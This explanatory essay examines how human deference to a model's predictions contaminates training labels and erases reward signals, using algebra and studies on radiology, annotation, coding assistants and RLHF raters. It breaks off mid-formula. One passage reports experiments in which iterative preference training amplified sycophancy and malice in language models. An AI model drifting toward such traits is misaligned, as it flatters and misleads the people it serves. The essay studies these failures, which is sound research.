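# Training on human labels that the model has influenced, and how deference erases the reward signal

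## How does a model's prediction get into its own training labels?

Many machine-learning systems learn from labels that people supply, often after seeing the system's own prediction. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has marked, an annotator corrects outlines that a model has drawn, or a programmer accepts a line of code that an editor has suggested. If developers store these responses and train the next version of the model on them, some of what it learns is what the old version predicted. How much depends on how often people judge for themselves, which developers can seldom tell from the stored data.

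### Labels, losses and rewards

A label is the answer paired with a training example, such as "positive" for an X-ray. During training, the model predicts an answer for each example, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

The loss measures how far a model's prediction is from the label, even if the label is wrong. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes a healthcare company that trains a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses. Doctors make mistakes, but establishing every patient's true condition would cost too much, so the company trains and evaluates the model on how well it matches the doctors' diagnoses. A model with zero loss would reproduce those diagnoses, including the mistakes.

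Reinforcement learning uses a reward, a number that scores something the model did. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer to any given question is, so chatbot developers get the reward from people, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

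The middle step is ordinary training on labels. The reward model gives answer A a score r_A and answer B a score r_B, and the probability that a person prefers A is taken to be

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that the person chooses answer A, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 0.88. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the person chose. Developers can then use the fitted reward model to score any number of answers that no person has read, and those scores also reflect anything that swayed the raters.

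### A clinic and its X-rays

Suppose a clinic runs a model that marks each chest X-ray positive or negative for some disease. A human reader sees the X-ray with the model's mark already on it and either confirms or changes the mark. The clinic stores the final reading, and the model's developer periodically trains a new version on the stored readings. One cycle of deploying a model, collecting labels and training the next version on them is a *retraining round*. The developer could instead use reinforcement learning with an *agreement reward*, such as 1 when the final reading matches the model's mark and 0 when it does not.

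Real clinics come close to this. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes radiologists in routine practice who clicked "I agree" or "I disagree" with the AI's output, and the study team forwarded the clicks to the developer. The radiologists quoted in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* consider a way to send such feedback a "must-have". They want to flag recurring false alarms, such as nipple shadows and the leads of heart monitors. The request is sensible because they notice these errors first, but it means they would give labels while looking at the model's prediction.

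The model's mark is *m*, and the reading that the clinic stores is *y*. The reader's *independent judgement*, *h*, is what the reader would have decided without seeing the mark. An *assisted label* comes from a person who saw the model's prediction first, and a *blind label* comes from a person who did not. *Deference* means adopting the model's prediction as one's own answer without an independent check. The *deference rate*, *d*, is the share of cases in which the reader defers, from 0 to 1.

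One reader may confirm a model's positive mark because they studied the film and agree that there is a shadow, while another defers to the mark to get through the list faster. Both leave the same entry in the database. Once a reader has seen the mark, *h* can no longer be observed, because it is the label they would have given without seeing it.

The simplest model of a label treats each case as a weighted coin toss:

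y = m with probability d, and y = h with probability 1 − d.

Suppose the reader's independent judgement matches the model's mark on 900 of 1,000 X-rays. A reader who never defers changes the other 100 marks. The expected number of changes falls to 50 at d = 0.5, 20 at d = 0.8 and zero at d = 1. In general, if *a* is the share of cases in which *h* and *m* match, the expected share of stored labels that match the mark is d + (1 − d)a, which is 98% when a = 0.9 and d = 0.8.

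Deference can make the labels more accurate. Suppose the model's mark is right on 70 of the 100 disputed films and the reader is right on the other 30. A reader who always defers then stores 30 wrong labels, compared with 70 for a reader who never defers. But those 30 are the films on which the reader would have corrected the model. Deferring removes these corrections from the data, and they were the only entries from which the next version could have learned that the present one was mistaken.

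The coin toss leaves out a lot. It uses a single *d* for every case, although readers may trust a negative mark more than a positive one. When the answer is a number or an outline, a person may move part of the way towards the model's prediction, but the coin toss allows only *m* or *h*. Some people also change suggestions that were right. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls this error overcorrection. Still, the coin toss is enough to follow the arithmetic, and *d* has a recognisable meaning in most settings where predictions become labels.

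### Five routes into the data

The most overt route is pre-annotation, in which a model fills in the labels and people review them. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) used it to build SAM 3, Meta's image-segmentation model, which traces the outline, or mask, of every object that fits a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". A model proposed masks, and annotators accepted or rejected them, then checked whether any object was missing. If an image failed this second check, people added, removed or redrew masks by hand. The first phase yielded 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team trained SAM 3 on these pairs, had it propose the masks for the next phase, and retrained it six times in the second phase and seven times in the third.

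Model drafts are attractive because they speed up labelling. *SurgSLOT* (2025) applies the same method to surgical video, with annotators correcting the drafts and a senior surgeon approving them. One annotator labelled 3 masks a minute by hand and 26 a minute with the model's drafts. In the original *Segment Anything* (2023), the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14 as the model improved. Some of this gain is surely real, because better drafts need less correction. But annotators would also save time by checking less, and the two effects can't be separated using timings alone.

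Pre-annotation is riskier when the right label depends on interpretation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) considers language models that suggest labels for complex social concepts in text. People tend to stay near the first plausible option they see, so they may confirm a label they would not have chosen on their own. Researchers then use the confirmed labels as the *reference standard*, the labels treated as correct when measuring accuracy, so the model's suggestions end up in the test set as well as the training set.

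The second route produces labels unintentionally. A professional makes a decision with the model's advice on screen, the institution records the decision, and a developer later treats the record as the truth. The X-ray clinic is an example, as is the healthcare company that Sühr and colleagues describe. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes a case in which investigators anticipated the problem while updating a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. Because diagnosing delirium is partly subjective, the deployed model's predictions could have biased the people assessing patients, so the investigators hid the predictions from them. Producing these blind labels took careful design and a lot of labour. According to the same article, more frequent updates will probably require automated data collection, and the easiest records to collect automatically are those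 that clinicians produce during their normal work.

Developers can also use the model's prediction as the label where a human label is missing. In the clinic, this would mean storing the model's mark for every film that no reader had time to open, so the developer would be choosing to set d = 1 for those films. Carion and colleagues partly did this. They trained a language model on the human accept-or-reject decisions from their first phase and had it do the checking, which roughly doubled the overall output and left people with the harder cases. They also used the mature system to build a set of 1.4 billion masks with no human involvement, compared with 52 million in the set that people helped to make.

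In medicine, a separate AI "judge" often labels cases in place of clinicians. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) accepts mixed schemes that reserve difficult cases for clinicians, as long as someone records the source of each label and random audits include cases the AI labelled. Several clinical models have already learned from judges' scores, but the paper found no prospective comparison of them that both isolated the effect of replacing clinicians' labels and used clinical measures independent of the judge. It is therefore still unknown whether replacing clinicians' labels does any harm.

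A fourth group of systems takes its labels from what users do. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing, though the actual reward is more complicated. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next training step. Cursor has since extended the method to its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users' responses become reward signals and a new version can ship every five hours.

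Edits and interventions can also serve as labels, as when a user rewrites half of a suggestion or stops an agent partway through a task. All such feedback is assisted, because users have to see what the model did before they can respond to it. A blind label would have to come from somewhere else, such as code that a programmer wrote with suggestions switched off.

The last way a model's prediction can enter its training labels is through RLHF raters, who increasingly need help to judge what models produce. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. In one part of the study, contractors reviewing answers started from a critique that CriticGPT had already filled in. They often kept its comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often added their own. The frequent deletions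 suggest that deference was far from complete. The help was also useful, since CriticGPT caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than the contractors did alone.

On this route, the prediction that sways the rater comes from the assistant, which need not be the model under training. Using a separate model gives only limited protection, because two models with a common origin may well overlook the same faults. McAleese and colleagues, for example, started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. In a larger experiment with 416 raters and 35,613 judgements, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that assisted raters corrected the AI's errors less often even when their overall accuracy rose. The same combination appeared with the 100 disputed X-rays.

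### Machine-made data and self-fulfilling predictions

Two better-known problems resemble this one. The first is *model collapse*, which can occur when developers repeatedly train a model on text or images that it generated. Rare facts and styles drop out of the data, and small mistakes grow. Lambert thinks developers can largely avoid this in practice by filtering the output, using several different models and mixing in human data. Assisted labels weaken the last remedy because they are recorded as human data. When the deference rate is high, a developer who adds them to dilute machine output is adding more machine output.

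The second is a prediction that changes the world. If enough traders act on a forecast that a share will fall, the share falls and the forecast comes true. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) distinguishes feedback loops by what the decision alters. In an "ML model" loop, the decision alters the data on which developers later train or validate the model. In an "outcome" loop, it alters the outcome itself before anyone has observed it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, keeps the same distinction. The X-ray clinic has an "ML model" loop, because reading the scan does not change whether the patient had the disease that day. Sühr and colleagues list this as one way their model differs from earlier work on performative prediction, since the quality of the labels changes while the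 truth stays fixed.

Outcome loops also occur in medicine. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. The doctor trusts it and gives palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The recorded label, "died", is accurate. The paper's simulation, however, represents this with a rule very close to the coin toss. When the model predicts death for a patient who would have lived, the label flips to "died" with a probability called the trust level. The trust level is a one-sided deference rate. Wrongly predicting survival changes nothing in this setting, because a patient who would die despite treatment dies whatever the model predicts.

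The two loops can have nearly the same arithmetic but differ in how easily the labels can be repaired. A second reader can take the clinic's film out of the archive years later and read it without the mark, but nobody can find out from the hospital's records whether the patient in palliative care would have survived. The loops can also occur together, for instance when a false positive on an X-ray leads to a treatment that damages the lung, and the next film shows the damage.

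## What happens when a model is retrained on such labels again and again?

One round of training on assisted labels copies some of the old model's errors into the new one. Over many rounds those errors can fade, persist or grow. For one reader and one kind of X-ray, a line of algebra shows when each happens.

### A constant deference rate

Take a group of chest X-rays that show the same faint shadow, so that the clinic's model cannot tell them apart. Let *h* now be the share of these films that the reader would call positive without seeing the marks, and let m(t) be the share that the model marks positive in retraining round t. The reader defers on a share *d* of the films, whichever way the model marked them. If the next model exactly reproduces the share of positives in the stored labels, then

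m(t+1) = (1 − d)h + d·m(t).

Subtracting h from both sides gives

m(t+1) − h = d(m(t) − h).

The model's error, meaning its distance from the reader's independent judgement, therefore shrinks by a factor of d each round.

Suppose h = 0.5 and the first model marks 0.9 of the films positive, an error of 0.4. At d = 0.5, the next three models mark 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55 positive, and the error after five rounds is 0.0125. At d = 0.9, the first retrained model still marks 0.86 positive, and the error after five rounds is about 0.24. At d = 1, the error stays at 0.4 because the stored labels are the old model's marks.

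A *fixed point* is a model that doesn't change when retrained on its own assisted labels. When d is below 1, the only fixed point is m = h. At d = 1, every model is a fixed point, however good or bad it is, and an agreement reward would be the same for all of them. In practice, a model at d = 1 would still drift. With 1,000 films in a round, chance alone typically moves a share of 0.9 by about 0.01, and no human judgement corrects the change. Over enough rounds, the share reaches 0 or 1 and stays there.

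By this algebra, retraining brings the model's judgments closer to the reader's, whether or not the reader is right. If 90% of these films show disease, the first model was right, and retraining at d = 0.5 makes it much less accurate within a few rounds.

It also assumes that the developer trains only on the newest labels. If the developer instead keeps every batch, with all batches the same size and the error of 0.4 in the first, five rounds at d = 0.5 leave an error of about 0.18 rather than 0.0125. Old data help, however, if they are cleaner than the new data, so a first batch of blind labels would keep later models close to h.

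This result also assumes that the model marks films positive in proportion to what it learned. Diagnostic software often shows only the likelier answer, which changes the result. Suppose h = 0.4, the model marks the whole group positive whenever more than half of its training labels were positive, and the first model does so. At a deference rate of d = 0.5, the stored labels are positive on 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 of the films. That is more than half, so every later model also marks every film positive. If the first model had marked them all negative, the stored share would have been 0.2, and every later model would have marked them all negative too. In this example, any deference rate above one sixth makes the positive marks permanent, even though the reader would call most of the films negative.

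### When the reader drifts towards the model

So far h has stayed the same, but people who work beside a model for years may start to judge as it does. Suppose the reader's own judgement moves a share *k* of the way towards the model each round:

h(t+1) = (1 − k)h(t) + k·m(t).

With d = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the first round takes the model from 0.9 to 0.86 and the reader from 0.5 to 0.54. Each round multiplies the gap between them by d − k, here 0.8, and both approach 0.7.

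The meeting point follows from a quantity that never changes. Substituting the two equations into k·m + (1 − d)h gives the same value in every round. Once the model and the reader agree on a common value L, that quantity equals (k + 1 − d)L, so

L = [k·m(0) + (1 − d)h(0)] / (k + 1 − d).

The first model therefore has a weight of k/(k + 1 − d) in the final answer. In this example the weight is one half, so half of the first model's error is permanent.

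| Deference rate d | Error after 5 rounds, no drift | Rounds to halve the error, no drift | Where both settle if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.38 | 69 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.40 | never | 0.90 |

How much of the original 0.4 remains depends on how fast the reader drifts compared with how often they judge independently. Even with k = 0.01 and d = 0.9, the first model has a weight of one eleventh, so about 0.04 never goes away. Without drift, all of the 0.4 would eventually disappear.

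Drift also makes blind labels from this reader an unreliable check on the model. If the clinic collected them after many rounds, they would match the model at 0.7, and the developer might conclude that the model was well calibrated. To discover that the reader and the model had both drifted, the clinic would need labels from before it started using the model, or from someone who had never worked with it.

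### The general condition for convergence

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when retraining converges for a much wider class of problems. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Their main theorem shows that retraining converges to a single stable model if changing the model changes the data only slightly, compared with how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best fit.

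The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have. Retraining converges to a stable model if ε is smaller than γ/β, and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ.

In the X-ray example, raising m by 0.1 raises the share of positive labels by 0.1 × d, so ε = d. With the squared loss (y − m)², β and γ both equal 2. The condition therefore reduces to d < 1, and the distance is multiplied by d each round, which matches the earlier direct calculation.

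Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if ε reaches γ/β. In one of their examples, the outcome is always on the opposite side of one half from the prediction, and retraining jumps between 0 and 1 forever instead of leaving the model frozen, as it does at d = 1.

Even when retraining converges, the stable model is not necessarily the one that scores best on the data it produces. The paper illustrates this with a biased coin whose odds move towards the prediction. In that example, a model that makes more extreme predictions than the stable one has the lowest loss, because extreme predictions make the coin easier to predict.

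The clinic has the same problem. At h = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the labels for a model at the fixed point are evenly split, and its average squared loss is 0.25. A model that marked every film positive would get positive labels on 95% of them, for a loss of 0.05. A developer who tried several models in the clinic and kept the one that best matched the resulting labels would therefore choose the useless model that marks every film positive. In this example, that happens whenever d is above one half. Ordinary retraining avoids this because it fits labels collected under the previous model and doesn't account for how the new model will change them.

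The theorem applies only when the loss curves upwards everywhere as the model's parameters vary, which excludes most neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the framework so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits assisted labels, because the model affects a reader's label only through the marks the reader sees.

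### Deference in one direction

In the recursion at d = 1, an error stays the same size. The error grew in a simulation by Adam and colleagues of doctors who trust a model's predictions of death. They used the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died, and set the first model's false positive rate so that it wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. They report that this rate "grows uncontrollably" with the number of updates when the simulated doctors always trust the model.

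The difference is that only false predictions of death can change a label. Consider a group of patients whom the model cannot tell apart, 10% of whom would die under ordinary treatment. The recorded deaths are this 10% plus any false alarms that the doctor trusted, so

m(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.9·d·m(t).

At d = 0.5 the model settles at predicting death for 18% of the group, at d = 0.9 for 53%, and at d = 1 for everyone. This happens even if the first model is right about the death rate. If it starts at the correct 10% and the doctor always trusts it, the next model predicts 19% and the one after it 27%. With two-way deference, the reader's remaining judgements bring the model back to h, but here the model settles at the wrong rate whenever d is above zero.

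In the simulation, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that was updated yearly did much better than one trained only once, on the records for 1996 and 1997, when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was one. False positives grew fastest when the update was a single small adjustment to the newest batch. Refitting on only the past year was also among the worst choices, although earlier work had recommended it because it adapted quickly when the hospital changed its record system. The safest methods kept all the data, including the original records from before deployment. This agrees with the arithmetic for the clinic, where old labels help if they are cleaner than new ones.

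Much of the damage did not show up in the AUC, or area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so it depends only on the order of the scores. In a test with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the AUC stayed level through 50 updates while the false positive rate climbed. The scores had risen enough to push more survivors over the alarm threshold, but the order of the patients had barely changed. The AUC did fall in the comparison of random forests. A falling AUC is therefore a useful warning, but a model can still be getting worse while its AUC holds steady.

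Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem, though leaving it alone was worse. After each update, Adam and colleagues reset the threshold to restore a 20% false positive rate on the training and update data combined. But some false alarms in those data now counted as correct predictions, so the model could meet the target there and still miss it on a clean test set.

The growth was considerably slower when doctors trusted the model less. The simulation also included doctors whose trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with the random forest, because the simulation based trust on the false positive rate on old records, where the random forest's rate fell. Real doctors could make the same mistake if they relied on a vendor's original validation figures.

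The paper proposes testing for the loop by checking whether the share of positive labels that the model predicted correctly jumps after deployment. As a remedy, the researchers tried leaving suspect records out of the update. Dropping every patient for whom the model had predicted death worked almost as well as removing exactly the corrupted records. Dropping only the least confident predictions of death worked less well than dropping positive labels at random. But dropping all predicted deaths also discards many real ones, so the model then learns about deaths mainly from the original records and the cases it missed.

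The researchers chose the levels of trust themselves and describe the study as a worst-case analysis. It shows what one-sided deference could do to a model, but not how often doctors defer in this way.

### Which fixed point, and how good is it?

Adam and colleagues knew which labels the model had corrupted. A company that trains on doctors' diagnoses usually doesn't know this about its labels, and it could see its model match them perfectly in every round while the model and the labels both got steadily worse. Sühr and colleagues built their theory around this problem. They describe a human-AI team with a curve called the *collaborative characteristic function*. The horizontal axis is the model's quality on its own, measured against the truth, and the vertical axis is the average quality of people's answers when they have that model's help.

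A company can use the curve to predict what retraining will do. Suppose a model scores 70% and people who use it score 80%. If the next model learns to reproduce their answers exactly (the paper's "perfect learning" assumption), it also scores 80%. The curve then shows how well people do with an 80% model, which gives the score of the model after that, and so on. Quality rises with each version where the curve lies above the diagonal, because people improve on the model's answers, and falls where the curve lies below it, because they make the answers worse. The process stops at a *stable point*, where people assisted by the model do exactly as well as the model alone.

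A continuous curve has at least one stable point, but it can have several. If it crosses the diagonal from below to above, a first model slightly worse than the level at the crossing will decline with retraining, while one slightly better will improve. Two companies with the same doctors and the same training method could therefore end up with models of very different quality. Neither could tell from its own labels how good its model was, because the model and the labels agree equally well at every stable point.

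To estimate such a curve, the researchers needed a task with a known right answer. They chose the knapsack problem, in which a person picks items of different weights and values to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, but with 18 items most people can't. Each participant had three minutes for each of 10 problems. The score was the value of the chosen items as a percentage of the best possible value. The researchers excluded 119 of the 1,408 people who completed the study for reloading the page or using the back button, which left 1,289.

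Some participants worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models that averaged between 72% and 92% of the best value. People without help scored 90.9%. Those with the worst model scored 89.4%, a difference that could have been chance, and those with the best model scored 92.6%. Participants outscored the worst model by about 17.5 points and the best by half a point, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers therefore estimated a stable point at about 92%.

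The model's quality had a small effect on people's answers. Raising the model's score by 20 points raised people's scores by about 3, a ratio of 0.16. If we use that ratio as the factor d in the recursion, the scores converge very fast. Starting from the 72% model, the next one would score 89.4%, and the one after it about 92%, if we interpolate linearly between the two ends of the measured curve. The ratio compares average scores, not how often people adopted a suggestion, so it is not quite a deference rate.

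The task probably favours independent judgement, because the screen showed the total value of the participant's own selection beside the model's, so anyone could see which was better. Even so, people sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the model's suggestion. Always choosing the better of the two would have raised the whole curve and its stable point. Bonuses of up to 20 pence per percentage point made no measurable difference, although the researchers tested them only on people working without a model. A radiologist has no such total to show whether the software's reading or their own is closer to the truth, so the curve for X-rays could look very different.

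The researchers did not retrain any model on assisted labels in this experiment. To save money, they trained all six models on optimal solutions, drew straight lines between the six results, and read the convergence to 92% off that curve. It is also doubtful that a model would learn perfectly from its labels. When the researchers later trained models on participants' solutions, the models' scores covered a range wider than 72% to 92%, although the participants averaged about 90%. If every round of training lost 5 points, the same straight-line estimate would put the stable model at about 87%, with people who used it scoring about 92%. The latest version of the paper, from October 2024, discusses imperfect learning in an appendix and concludes that a stable point still exists if the training errors consistently push quality in one direction. The researchers call the study a proof of concept,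 which seems right.

### Models trained on their own output

Imperfect learning matters more when its errors accumulate. Suppose each round of training adds an error *b* in the same direction, so that the model marks slightly more films positive than its labels justify:

m(t+1) = (1 − d)h + d·m(t) + b.

The total error then approaches b/(1 − d). At d = 0.5 it is twice the error of a single round, and at d = 0.9 it is ten times as large. At d = 1, only the ends of the scale limit the error.

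Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a bound of the same form for models that train on a mixture of new human labels and their own predictions. Here d is the share of new examples that the model labels. If the model labels 80% of them, its bias can grow to at most five times the error of a single round, provided that this error doesn't increase as the dataset grows. The experiments involved no human deference, but they are still relevant because a reader who defers to the model records the same label as an automatic labeller would.

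In the most stable experiment, half of the true labels in a set of small images were "dog". After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new images, it predicted "dog" only 0.8 points more often, and its overall accuracy had improved by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown. In another experiment, a model was trained to describe people's activities in photographs. For activities where most of the people in the data were women, 70% of the labels were "female", but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After sixteen more rounds, this rose to 97%, or 95% when people labelled half of the new photographs. For activities with mostly male labels, the predictions shifted towards "male". The large error in a single round was the warning sign, and the bound had correctly predicted that the bias in this loop could keep growing.

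The image models differed partly in how they handled uncertainty. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs that could equally show a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset where two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the more likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse", and if it labels as many photographs as the dataset already contains, the share of "nurse" labels rises to 83%. A model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the data keeps the share at 67%. The X-ray software that showed only the more likely mark got stuck for the same reason.

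Text generation followed this pattern. The researchers repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on data that included its own sentence completions. When the model searched for the most probable completion, the average number of quotation marks per output, a rough measure of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it drew words at random from the more likely ones, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers then overfitted the model that used the search, so that it nearly memorised its training data, and the final number was 0.8 instead of 5.7. However, the text became less coherent and the model copied more of its training data.

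More recent work suggests that plain copying rarely makes a trait stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or general malice, then trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. This corresponds to d = 1, because there were no human labels. The recursion predicts that the trait should persist, and mostly it either persisted or faded. In 270 runs that used freely written documents, the trait grew markedly in only 12. With chat responses, growth was also rare, and it was sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one case, superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples but decayed with 26. With larger datasets, traits could last for at least 20 rounds without getting stronger.

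Preference training, by contrast, reliably amplified the traits when each round continued from the previous round's weights, in some runs to an extreme. The experiments used direct preference optimisation, which makes a language model more likely to give preferred answers and less likely to give rejected ones, without a separate reward model. In every round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Copying gives each new model a fixed target, but here the target moved further from the original each time. When traits grew in the copying experiments, the text was usually obviously broken, as with an "optimistic" model that produced little except lucky emojis. The preference-trained models often remained fairly coherent, so a developer could more easily miss the change.

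Roe and colleagues used a rule that always favoured the newest model, rather than asking people which answers they preferred. The rule stood in for users whose tastes have followed the model's and who want more of the same. Real users might object once the flattery became excessive, though an automatic judge might not. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that if an AI judge overlooks something missing from computer-written clinical notes, retraining the note-writing model on the judge's verdicts may make the omission persist or become more common.

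Restarting from the original weights in every round removed nearly all of the growth in the preference experiments. In the one setting where a trait still grew, it stopped growing after the second round. Restarting would not help the X-ray clinic, though, because the recursion already assumes that every new model is a fresh fit to the latest labels, and the new model learns the old model's errors from those labels.

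## Why does full deference make every decision look equally good?

An agreement reward is 1 whenever the reader's final reading matches the model's mark, so if the reader always defers, every mark earns 1, right or wrong. Partial deference reduces the difference in reward between good and bad marks but doesn't eliminate it.

### The gap between two marks

Let *a* be the mark that the reader sees on an X-ray. With probability d the reader adopts it, and the reward is 1. With probability 1 − d the reader judges independently, and the reward is 1 only if h = a. The expected reward is therefore

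R(a) = d + (1 − d)·P(h = a).

For two possible marks, a and b, the first term is the same and cancels:

R(a) − R(b) = (1 − d)·[P(h = a) − P(h = b)].

Suppose 80% of readers, judging independently, would call a certain X-ray positive. With no deference, the average reward is 0.80 for marking it "positive" and 0.20 for marking it "negative". At d = 0.9 the averages are 0.98 and 0.92, and at d = 1 both are 1. The average reward for "negative" rises from 0.20 to 0.92 as deference goes from zero to 0.9, even though the model has not improved.

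The cancellation requires readers to defer equally often to both marks. If they defer to one mark more often, the gap can widen, close or change sign.

### How many trials it takes

A developer can still find the better mark at any d below 1, given enough readings. Suppose *n* readers see the X-ray marked positive and another *n* see it marked negative. Each reward is 0 or 1, so its variance is v = R(1 − R), and the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √((v₊ + v₋)/n). Setting the gap equal to two standard errors gives

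n = 4(v₊ + v₋) / gap².

| Deference rate d | Reward for "positive" | Reward for "negative" | Trials of each mark | Trials of each with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 104 | 660 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 1,100 | 57,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The figure of 4 is rough, because the formula works poorly for so few trials.

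At d = 0.9 the gap is a tenth of its original size and its square is a hundredth, which would require a hundred times as many trials if the variance stayed the same. But the variance falls too, because when nearly every reward is 1, the only variation comes from the few readers who overrule the mark, and their number is proportional to 1 − d. Dividing this variance by the squared gap, which is proportional to (1 − d)², gives about 11/(1 − d) trials of each mark. At d = 0.9, the 104 trials of each mark contain about 2 overruled positives and 8 overruled negatives. At d = 0.99, the 1,100 trials of each mark contain about 2 and 9, so the developer has to pay for ten times as many readings to get nearly the same evidence.

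The last column adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every reward. Such noise could come from a satisfaction rating that the developer mixed in, or from errors in a learned reward model. It does not shrink when readers defer more, so the number of samples needed grows as 1/(1 − d)². This column is the more realistic one for RLHF, which always trains the language model on a learned reward model's scores rather than directly on the rater's labels.

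### From the reward to the update

*Policy-gradient* methods are a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The training program samples a decision and subtracts a baseline, usually the average reward for that input, from the decision's reward. The difference is called the *advantage*. Training makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

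Suppose the model marks the X-ray positive with probability π. The average update to the log-odds of "positive" is then proportional to

π(1 − π)·[R(positive) − R(negative)].

At π = 0.5 this is 0.15 without deference, 0.015 at d = 0.9, 0.0015 at d = 0.99 and zero at d = 1. As long as d is below 1, the model eventually marks the film positive every time, because "positive" always earns a little more. Ordinary training on the readers' independent labels would lead it to mark the film positive only 80% of the time.

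Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the same slowdown in language models. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks two answers correctly. They prove that a reward model that ranks perfectly can still train a language model extremely slowly if it gives likely answers nearly the same score. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect reward model with more widely spread scores sometimes did better than the true reward. An agreement reward at d = 0.99 has this problem because it correctly ranks "positive" above "negative", but by only 0.006.

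Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would restore the gap, but the developer would still need the same number of readings, because the random variation in the samples would grow by the same factor. The multiplication would speed up training if the developer knew the expected rewards exactly. At d = 1 the gap is zero, and multiplying the rewards leaves it at zero.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) give a more general account of training with an unreliable checker. They define J as the probability that a correct answer earns the reward minus the probability that an incorrect one does. If readers were always right when they judged independently, J would be 1 − d. According to their theory, training with a positive J leads to the same result as training with a perfect checker, but takes longer. At J = 0, the reward would favor neither correct nor incorrect answers, and with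 a negative J, the model would come to give mostly wrong answers. They also trained a small language model to write Python while corrupting its rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Their rule of thumb is that J = 0.5 doubles the training needed. Their formula for late training gives a smaller increase, to about 1.4 times as much, if every correct answer is rewarded, as it would be if readers erred only by deferring. Either way, moderate deference slows learning but does not misdirect it, as long as the deference is the same for every decision.

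Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards artificially. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports preregistered experiments with real software tests that pass some faulty programs, much as a deferring reader passes some wrong marks. J was positive. The share of wrong answers fell in one of the three families of experiments, as the theory predicts, and stayed flat in the other two, even when the researchers trained for twice as long. A positive J therefore seems to keep wrong answers from multiplying, but it may not remove existing ones in a useful amount of time.

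### When a whole group earns the same reward

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain the usual setting. A model answers a maths problem several times, and an automatic checker gives each answer 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward μ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

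advantage of answer i = (R_i − μ) / σ.

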